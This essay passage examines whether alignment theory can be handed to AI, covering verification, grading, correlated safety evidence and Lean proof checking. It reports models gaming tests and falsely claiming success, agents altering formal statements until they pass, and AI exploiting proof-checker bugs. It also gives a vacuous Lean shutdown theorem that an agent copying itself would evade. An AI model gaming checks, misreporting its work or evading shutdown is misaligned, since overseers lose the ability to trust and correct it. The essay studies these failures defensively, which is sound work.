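Part of the contrast between theorems and open-ended research probably reflects a real difference in ability. Companies can train models on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no comparable supply of good definitions. The contrast also arises partly because a proof counts as a success as soon as Lean accepts it, while a new concept counts only after people have used it and found it helpful. Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about the value of logical induction a year after they first saw it. If an AI system had proposed an equally good idea in the summer of 2026, few people would recognize its value yet.

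In mathematics, forecasts based on AI's current weaknesses have been unreliable. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal there was a good baseline for what to expect of a leading model. Within about a year, AI systems were resolving conjectures that professionals had failed to resolve for decades. The Riemann hypothesis went from untouched to proved in about three months. Anyone who rejected premise 2 in August because AI could not solve the deepest problems would have had to drop that argument by the end of November.

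Nobody has a similar record for conceptual work. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, but mostly on tasks that its researchers can test, and Epoch AI's study compares models at a single time. Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect slower progress on some alignment problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because training for each one took half an hour. Faults that appear only after days of work give slower feedback, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

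Researchers no longer have much reason to wait before giving some questions in agent foundations to AI. For example, Wyeth and Hutter left open whether a standard rescaling of the probabilities repairs their self-predicting agent in environments that involve chance. That question is close to the form in which Anderson would send a problem to a language model. If answering it costs about as much as OpenAI's ten results did, it might take a few thousand dollars. A researcher could try this now and work on other problems themselves.

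Ontology identification is different because the story of the diamond maximiser doesn't specify what a formula would have to do to find the diamonds in a new theory of physics. A 2026 system asked to solve the problem from that story would certainly return an answer, probably with theorems, but it would have to choose those conditions itself. Its proofs would show only that its formula met the conditions it chose.

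## Whether an answer is easier to check than to find

Premise 3 is that humans can tell good foundational theory from bad. For the diamond problem, that means judging whether an AI system has chosen the right success conditions. Supporters of deferral usually think people can do this, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

Suppose you want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. You could divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and you would succeed at the 24th, which is 89. If somebody tells you the numbers are 89 and 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. For the product of two twenty-digit primes, the check is still one multiplication, but the search by division would take more than 200 quadrillion steps. Similarly, you can check a finished sudoku grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in its rows,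 columns and boxes, even if the puzzle took an hour to solve.

In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, notes that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, some problems are harder to solve than to check.

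Both of these checks depend on having an exact rule for what counts as a solution. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of shopping for a fridge. He can't write a program that outputs "yes" exactly when a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof that one fridge was the best wouldn't help him either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. A commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense, since nobody has defined it. That is true, and it is also true of agent foundations wherever the field lacks a problem statement.

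*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear success criteria that experts agree on, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a definition of trust captures what people meant is a fuzzy task, and premise 3 depends on how hard such tasks are to supervise.

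### Evidence that checking is easier

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned physics, software, computer chips and theoretical computer science. Theoretical computer science is the example closest to agent foundations. He thinks a mediocre researcher in that field can recognise an important new concept without being able to invent one, even in areas nobody has formalised yet. He believes the same about philosophy and alignment, but accepts that the evidence there is less objective.

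People also regularly pay for work they couldn't do themselves. Leike points out that customers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and that employers judge their employees' work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do. But he also notes that nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, so poor products stay on sale.

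Wentworth thinks most products are more like the supplements. He expects that if he deeply researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Since he didn't know to look for them, the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. But another commenter's research into popular products mostly turned up clever features they hadn't noticed. Neither offers a systematic survey.

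Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of them. Leike considers this a very high rate of agreement for so little effort.

The figure is less impressive after allowing for chance. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees that chose at random would agree on

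$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of them. At 77% agreement, each committee accepts 11.5% of all papers against the other's judgement, so the other committee would reject 46% of the papers that one accepts. The reviewers clearly detect something about quality, but their decision on a borderline paper isn't reliable. Machine-learning papers also contain experiments. Leike himself writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress, so two committees on agent foundations would probably agree less often.

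Leike also gives cases in which checking is harder. You can write your signature more easily than a stranger can tell whether it is genuine. If you aren't allowed to run a piece of code, it may be easier to write your own version than to find a hidden flaw. Rice's theorem makes this plausible, because it implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A reviewer has to judge only one program at a time, and she can reject any that she doesn't understand, but the greater danger is that she wrongly thinks she understands one.

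Running the code matters because most everyday checks involve trying the product. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may have few tasks in which people can safely try an answer, observe the outcome and correct it. Christiano partly agrees. He expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time. He concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. His examples from physics and computer chips therefore support premise 3 less strongly, because researchers in those fields can run experiments.

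### Judging work you could not do yourself

Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky (2022), who argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't check the plans of an AI more intelligent than they are. Such an AI considers options they would never think of, and its plans affect a world they only partly understand. If people could foresee every effect of its plans, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that area. He concludes that no output of such an AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before acting on it.

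One of his examples is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, even without any deception, because the machine depends on physics that was unknown at the time. But given the parts, they could have built the machine and felt the cold air. People can't safely test a theory of trust the same way, by building a much smarter successor and seeing what happens.

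But a theory, unlike a machine, has the advantage of consisting of explanations. An AI that supplied the physics along with the design could have taught a patient scholar to understand both, much as students now learn about infinity in Soares's example. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weaker against theory than against plans for action. However, a student who has learned a concept may still be unable to tell whether it is the right one to build on.

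In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) thinks the main problem is the ignorance of the people who ask for the work. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular, and seven would need seven dimensions. The expert fails to explain this, and the client concludes that her request is possible in principle.

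Wentworth describes several ways such a project can go wrong. The expert may deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. The client and the expert may each wrongly believe they understand the other. Even an honest expert who ignores the incoherent parts of the request may guess wrong about what the client wanted. The client may also hire the wrong expert, and Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham's remark that people without good taste can't recognize a good designer. A developer has a similar problem when deciding which behavior to encourage in an AI.

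The client may not notice any of these failures. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects its internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has no particular connection with what will happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, but the same difficulty would remain. People usually improve a method by fixing whatever goes wrong, which they can't do if they don't notice the failure.

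The sketch is a parody, and readers objected that non-experts work successfully with experts every day. Wentworth replied that in most of these cases the customer either could have done the work or is buying something so standard that other experts would notice if it was bad. His uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a simple app to keep track of his customers and could see that the result was slow and full of bugs. But according to Wentworth, he couldn't tell competent developers from incompetent ones, and he probably didn't know how much better a competent developer's app would have been. A bad definition in agent foundations might have no visible flaws at all.

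A better way of presenting the AI's work could prevent some errors. Wentworth tells a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers looked identical, so pilots kept pulling up the wheels as they landed. Adding a small rubber wheel to one lever solved the problem, but somebody first had to know which mistake the pilots were making. Similarly, the designer of a tool for judging alignment research would need to understand alignment.

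He therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand over alignment research to study its hardest parts first. They needn't become complete experts, because even partial understanding makes them more likely to notice a mistake. In his 2024 essay he says Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is in general, but he still thinks people have a real chance of outsourcing most alignment work. His practical advice is fairly close to Christiano's, since Christiano also wants human research to continue.

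### Training an AI on human grades

Developers might hope to train an AI until it is a better judge than they are. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, describes a "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they reward an AI for answers they agree with, it will learn to repeat their bad ideas. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that human graders make regular, predictable errors, and that an AI that learns exactly what they reward will learn those errors too.

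Clymer thinks developers can avoid this by grading how an AI changes its beliefs. Graders would check whether it responds sensibly to new evidence and finds the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than ones such as whether to make guns legal. He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who can't put the stone on the target but can help it slide in the right direction. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and let them debate important questions.

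The method's main advantage over grading answers is that the graders don't need to hold correct opinions at the start. Clymer also requires only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would without them. He suggests a test in which developers withhold recent research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. This would work well in a field whose recent discoveries are uncontroversial, but in agent foundations the examiners would first have to agree on which recent results were real progress.

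Clymer accepts that the method fails if the agents mainly want approval. A critic objected that even agents that try hard could produce "slop", meaning work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that developers would train the agents to find such flaws themselves, and that this would work to the extent that people can identify the agents' subtle mistakes. For foundational theory, his answer assumes much of what premise 3 is supposed to establish. The training could still help if graders can spot subtle mistakes in easier fields and the agents' skill at finding them carries over, but people can't directly measure that skill on questions they can't grade.

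### The same problem in human research

If people know too little to judge an AI's theory, they may also know too little to judge each other's. Leike argues that a person who solved alignment would then be unable to convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it separately. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly argues that if new ideas weren't easier to understand than to invent, good ideas would have no advantage in public debate. The reviewer doesn't think we live in such a world.

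Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion for his own field. He wrote in 2022 that AI safety "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that a billion dollars of extra funding would mostly produce noise. Someone who agrees with him can't object to deferral by arguing that human research is safe. But the reply doesn't successfully defend premise 3, because human researchers and AI assistants could both fail to develop the theory.

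People who spend years on a problem learn which definitions fail and why, so they get better at judging work on it. Wentworth uses this to answer the objection, arguing that people who can't judge alignment research today may be able to after they have done more of it. Someone who receives a finished theory from an AI misses most of that training. The AI could supply a record of its failed attempts, but a person would still need time to study it. This is a reason to keep some people working on foundational theory, even if AI systems do most of it.

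The comparison with human research also depends on whether AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes as people. If their mistakes are harder to notice, reviewers could be good enough to check theory written by people but not theory written by AI systems.

### Errors that human reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI mistakes will be harder to notice. They consider a chain in which AI agents and human researchers study whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The agents and researchers combine many pieces of research into a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the new agent is to be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, developers put the new agent to work, and it helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research, but worry that the assessment could look convincing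 and still be badly wrong.

Much of the work behind a safety assessment is fuzzy because researchers can't release a powerful AI into dangerous situations to see how it behaves. Instead, they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment work because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often judged badly and been corrected by later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, despite little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before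 anyone found the error.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons reviewers may find them harder to catch when AI does the research.

Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find, because it penalises the errors reviewers notice and tends to leave the ones they don't. Suppose a batch of AI research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. Now suppose training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. The next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, so reviewers catch 9 and miss 17. The research has improved, but by much less than the reviewers would think, because the number of errors they catch has fallen by 88% and the number they miss by only about a third. If the AI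 also learned to present its weak points more persuasively, the number of missed errors could rise.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. An agent writing a secret test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would alert the AI being tested. Reviewers can learn to check file names, but a model may also recognise who wrote a text from clues that a person wouldn't notice. A reviewer with long experience of human mistakes would have no reason to check for those clues.

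Some alignment solutions may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all. This would be a serious problem for premise 3, but reviewers would usually know that they hadn't understood. They could refuse to rely on the argument, though they would then lose whatever it offered.

AI agents can produce papers much faster than people can read them, so there will be more errors in total and more pressure to review quickly. If a safety assessment draws on thousands of papers, there can also be more hidden connections between them. Different AI agents are also likely to make related errors, because they share training data, training methods and often the same weights.

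Bowkis and colleagues cite test results for models that were current in May 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models often misrepresent hard work, but they include only the cases that someone caught, not the errors that reviewers missed, which the paper didn't measure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to find. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods, which also includes only the cases that someone noticed.

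The risk grows when agents start to choose the measures of success. A flawed measure affects all the research that uses it as a target, while a flaw in one paper affects only that paper and whatever builds on it. In agent foundations, if an AI proposes a slightly wrong definition of trust and other agents prove a thousand theorems about it, the error makes every theorem less useful.

### Ten favourable papers

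People can draw the wrong conclusion from sound papers if they combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. The papers look strong together, but they may all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new AI is scheming. Each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the AI is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten results are favourable. If the papers are independent, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk as

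$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.000017$$

or 0.0017%. Most people would consider that safe enough for almost any purpose.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false. In that case, each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the AI is scheming. The probability of ten favourable results from a scheming AI becomes

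$$0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035$$

For a safe AI it is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The risk is therefore

$$\frac{0.035}{0.035 + 0.349} \approx 9\%$$

which is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, from exactly the same ten results.

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
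| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 9.1% |

After about five papers, more of the same kind reduce the risk very little. Even a million couldn't bring it below 9%, because they would provide no evidence about the assumption.

The error can arise even if every paper reports its own result correctly. A careful researcher calculating the chance that a scheming AI passes a single test would allow for the doubtful assumption being false, and would report 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 36%, instead of 30%. But somebody who multiplied ten such figures together as if they were independent would put the risk at less than 0.01%, still far below 9%.

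People might protect themselves by trusting AI research less. Critics of Bowkis and colleagues' argument expect this, and think the main result would be wasted effort, with millions of AI papers counting for no more than thousands of human ones. Suppose a sceptical reader assumes that a scheming AI would pass each test 70% of the time. After ten favourable papers she would put the risk at about 7%, which is close to the right answer. After thirty she would put it at about 0.05%, which is too low, because she has discounted each paper separately when she also needed to discount the whole collection for the weakness the papers share.

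Anyone combining the results of several papers has to know what the papers have in common. A shared technique is easy to spot, but papers can also be connected through the biases of their reviewers or the training that all the agents share. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when every pair in it is independent. Suppose you toss two fair coins and write down how each one lands and whether they match. Any one of these three facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but any two determine the third. An agent could select a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but then people would have to trust its selection.

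Independent evidence lowers the risk much more than additional evidence of the same kind. If an eleventh paper has the same error rates but doesn't use the doubtful assumption, a favourable result from it lowers the risk from 9% to about 3%. Examining the assumption directly can help even more. Research that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 1%. In agent foundations the shared assumption is often a definition, so a year spent testing the definition could be worth more than any number of correct theorems that depend on it.

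## What a proof assistant can certify

People increasingly use programs called proof assistants to check that a theorem follows from its definitions. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. If AI systems write foundational theory in Lean, people won't have to check the proofs line by line. Premise 3 then depends on how well people can check everything else.

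### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Somebody first has to define "even": a number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k. Next comes the theorem statement, which is that m + n is even whenever m and n are. The proof comes last. Evidence that m is even is a number a with m = 2a, and evidence that n is even is a number b with n = 2b. Then

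$$m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$$

so the proof is a recipe that takes a and b and returns a + b, with this calculation attached.

Lean stores a proof as a proof term, a complete expression in its underlying logic. Every statement in this logic is a type, just as "whole number" and "text" are types in programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks the proof by checking that the term has the right type, much as other software checks that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number.

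People and AI systems usually write short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean runs them to build the proof term. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a faulty tactic does no harm, because the finished term is accepted only if it passes a check by a small program called the kernel. It therefore doesn't matter much who wrote the proof or how.

A proof may also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets you pick an object from any nonempty collection, and the third lets you treat equivalent things, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. The list also reveals missing proofs, because Lean treats each gap as an extra axiom. Jason Rute (2025) advised people who submit AI-written proofs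 that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Anyone who wants to rely on a checked theorem still has to consider four things:

1. whether the kernel works correctly;
2. whether the axioms are acceptable;
3. whether the theorem statement means what its author claims;
4. whether each definition in the statement, and each definition underneath those, means what its name suggests.

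The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may have been written to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-written proofs in this category. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. This stops an AI from quietly changing the theorem, but it doesn't help if the person wrote the wrong statement.

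### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, that Lean accepted. Lothar Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

In fact it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check in one unusual kind of definition, so it could be made to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) warns that before the fix, a proof using the bug could get past even Comparator.

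The file had also passed a second, independently written kernel called nanoda, which had a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that the first had missed, and he compares storing complete proof terms for them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that the nanoda bug had been public and fixed for a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Both points are fair. Two unrelated bugs rarely let the same false proof through by accident, but an AI trying to get past both kernels can search for a pair that does.

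AI has also helped repair the kernel. In October 2026, de Moura announced four additional kernels in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in that kernel, though the compiler that turns it into a running program could still contain bugs. A translation into another programming language, with its own compiler, guards against such bugs.

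The consistency proof assumes that a certain set theory is itself consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency, a fact closely related to Löb's theorem. Lean's assumptions are only slightly stronger than those most mathematicians accept. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean has the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory plus an axiom that provides infinitely many extremely large infinite sets.

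Bugs elsewhere in Lean can mislead people too. The security company Trail of Bits found one in the code that cuts up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the check marks of a verified theorem next to a very short, meaningless proof. Developers can fix bugs like these once for everyone. Wrong theorem statements are harder to deal with, because each new theorem can introduce another.

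### Statements that mean something else

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author or reader thinks it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from a first course in analysis, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set.) For a function f on a set K, a faithful version is

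$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

meaning that some point x is at least as high as every other point. Swapping the first two parts gives

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

which is true of every function, because you can choose x to be y itself. Lean accepts both statements as well formed. It also accepts the first one without the condition that K contains at least one point, which makes the theorem false.

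A formal statement that is false by mistake is less dangerous than one that is too easy. Nobody will ever prove the false statement, and someone will eventually ask why, whereas an AI will prove the easy one and report success. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found sixteen false statements in a standard benchmark, some caused only by missing brackets.

Several groups measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from a Google DeepMind project, audits 100 of the 7,559 human-reviewed mathematical statements in its collection. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 textbook statements. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs and reports experts' judgments of its translations of individual steps.

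| Study | Translations examined | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 reviewed statements | at least 14% |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | Statements from graduate-level analysis | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, agent running GPT-5.2 | 227 | at least 54 (24%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 454 | at least 4 (0.9%) |
| *LeanSide*, correct steps | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
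| *LeanSide*, incorrect steps | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study made far fewer errors than the older one. An older model grading their translations rejected 54, but a closer review found real errors in only four of those. However, the statements came from textbooks, and Lean's mathematical library already defines most of the concepts they use. A new theory of trust would need definitions that nobody has used before.

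In *LeanSide*, translations were least reliable where the student had made a mistake, which is where a check is most useful. If a student multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't match, for example, Lean rejects a direct translation of the step. The AI then changes the translation until Lean accepts it, and in doing so corrects the error it was supposed to expose. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that feedback from Lean helped their agent produce many more statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of these extra statements failed the test of meaning. The compiler's feedback removes the errors it can detect and leaves the others, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that human approval will have a similar effect.

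Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still reasonable problems, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. So only 3% of the audited statements could have given an AI credit for proving too little. Some of the project's corrections also improved the original mathematics. For example, contributors formalizing one of Erdős's questions found that it needed several conditions he had left out. Finding such missing conditions is a small-scale form of deconfusion that AI systems can help with.

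The formal proof and the written explanation can also differ. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof establishes a formal statement that the *Formal Conjectures* project had already prepared, so there is little doubt about the theorem. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the paired formal and written versions in OpenAI's October collection of papers also differ. About 45% of those papers came with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that nobody had yet tested much of that code systematically. Most engineers would learn a theory of trust from the written version, so a mistake there could mislead them even if the formal theorem was correct.

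### A shutdown theorem that every agent satisfies

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a formal proof that an agent never resists being shut down. The AI decides to count an action as resistance if it lowers the chance of shutdown, and writes this:

```lean
structure Move where
  before : Nat  -- chance of shutdown before the action, in percent
  after  : Nat  -- chance of shutdown after the action, in percent

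def Resists (m : Move) : Prop :=
  m.after - m.before < 0

theorem never_resists (agent : Nat → Move) (t : Nat) :
    ¬ Resists (agent t) :=
  Nat.not_lt_zero _
```

The first block records the chance of shutdown before and after an action. The second defines resistance as a decrease in that chance. The theorem is that the agent does not resist, whatever it does at time t. The last line is the proof, which the kernel accepts.

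The mistake is in the type "Nat", which covers only whole numbers from zero upwards. Because it has no negative numbers, Lean's designers chose, for convenience, to make subtractions like 0 − 1 equal 0. If an action cuts the chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%, the change should be −80, but Lean computes 10 − 90 = 0. No result can be below zero, so no action counts as resistance, and the theorem is true even of an agent that destroys its own off switch.

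A reader who knows this convention could notice the problem in the definition, but it is easier to test an obvious case. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown from 90% to 0% should count as resistance, yet Lean can prove in one line that it doesn't. Small checks like this are called test lemmas, and the *Formal Conjectures* collection contains 2,144 of them. Another sign of a problem is that the theorem assumes nothing about the agent. A result that holds for every possible agent can't depend on anything the developers did to make this one safe.

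*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses the same convention to build a false proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its statement of the conjecture replaces exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof. Calculating a single case, such as 20, reveals the trick because 3 + 3 does not equal 20.

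Completely empty definitions also appear without anyone intending to deceive. *Beyond Correctness* describes an attempt to formalize papers automatically, in which the first five files Lean accepted contained nothing. After the developers required some content, the AI defined a "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "true". Each new rule stopped one such failure but let another through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes programs that look for empty statements and counterexamples, but finding many defects still requires understanding what the statement was supposed to mean.

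Writing "m.after < m.before" instead of the subtraction easily repairs the shutdown definition. The theorem is then false for some agents, so a proof would need an assumption about this agent. If the AI assumed that the agent never lowers the chance of shutdown, the proof would be short but useless. A useful proof would derive that property from something the developers can control, such as how they trained the agent.

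Even the repaired definition has a gap. An agent could copy itself to another computer and then let people shut down the original. The original's chance of being shut down never falls, so the Lean definition would not count this as resistance. A test lemma about copying would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of copying first, and a more capable agent might find an option that nobody thought to test.

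### Formalizing Hironaka's theorem

The best-documented use of Lean for alignment theory so far is a formalization of a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka. Hironaka proved in 1964 that mathematicians can always smooth out the sharp points and crossings, called singularities, in shapes defined by polynomial equations over the real or complex numbers. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point where x and y are both zero. But the points x = t², y = t³ trace out the whole curve as t runs along a straight line, so the smooth line can replace the curve.

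Researchers in singular learning theory use this result to study neural networks. A network's loss measures its errors for given values of its internal numbers, called weights. Consider two tiny networks with two weights each. The first has the loss w₁² + w₂², which is zero at a single point. The second has the loss (w₁w₂)², which is zero along two crossing lines. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. The region where the loss is below 0.0001 has an area of

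$$\pi \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 \times 0.01 \times (1 + \ln 100) \approx 0.22$$

respectively, so the second network has about 700 times as much room for nearly perfect settings. Singular learning theory relates this room to how well a network copes with new data. Real losses are far more complicated, but Hironaka's theorem lets researchers change coordinates until the loss near any point looks like the second example, with weights multiplied together.

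The alignment organisation Resolution formalized the theorem in October 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a researcher first worked with AI agents on a short plan that people could follow and a detailed 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. A coordinating agent then carried out the detailed plan by starting other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and keep the project on track. This took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

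Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it eventually hopes to shape how models learn. This is encouraging because Avigad and colleagues warn that large AI-written formalizations often go unused. After an AI company formalized a theorem about packing spheres, the people already working on it found it easier to discard the code and start again, still with help from AI. Fermat's Last Theorem may be a similar case, since nobody seriously doubted it and few people will build on 13 million lines of code.

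Hironaka's theorem was also a favourable choice because its statement had been standard for sixty years. In December 2026 an anonymous sender gave two mathematicians about 4.5 million lines of Lean code for a proof that extends the result to number systems Hironaka's proof does not cover. *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) reports that the code compiled over several days. Bhatt and Kollár also posted explanations that a language model had written from the code, but don't guarantee that these describe it correctly.

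Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs in agent foundations are about idealised programs and Hironaka's theorem is about shapes, so neither kind of result is about a particular trained model.

### From a theorem to a trained network

One kind of theorem that could bring theory closer to real systems is an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution describes this as an assurance that a training method reaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, provided that quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. If p(n) is the chance of unsafe behaviour after n training examples and ε is the highest chance that people will accept, the guarantee is that some number N exists with

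$$p(n) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } n \ge N$$

An asymptotic guarantee doesn't give the size of N. Suppose that p(n) is 1/√n for one training method and 1/ln n for another. Both fall towards zero, so both methods have an asymptotic guarantee. The first method needs 10,000 examples to bring p(n) down to 1%, while the second needs e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, more than anyone could ever collect. A guarantee is much more useful if it includes a rate of convergence.

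Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution says it does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans instead to prove what follows from certain assumptions about the training process. Its researchers would then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never strictly hold.

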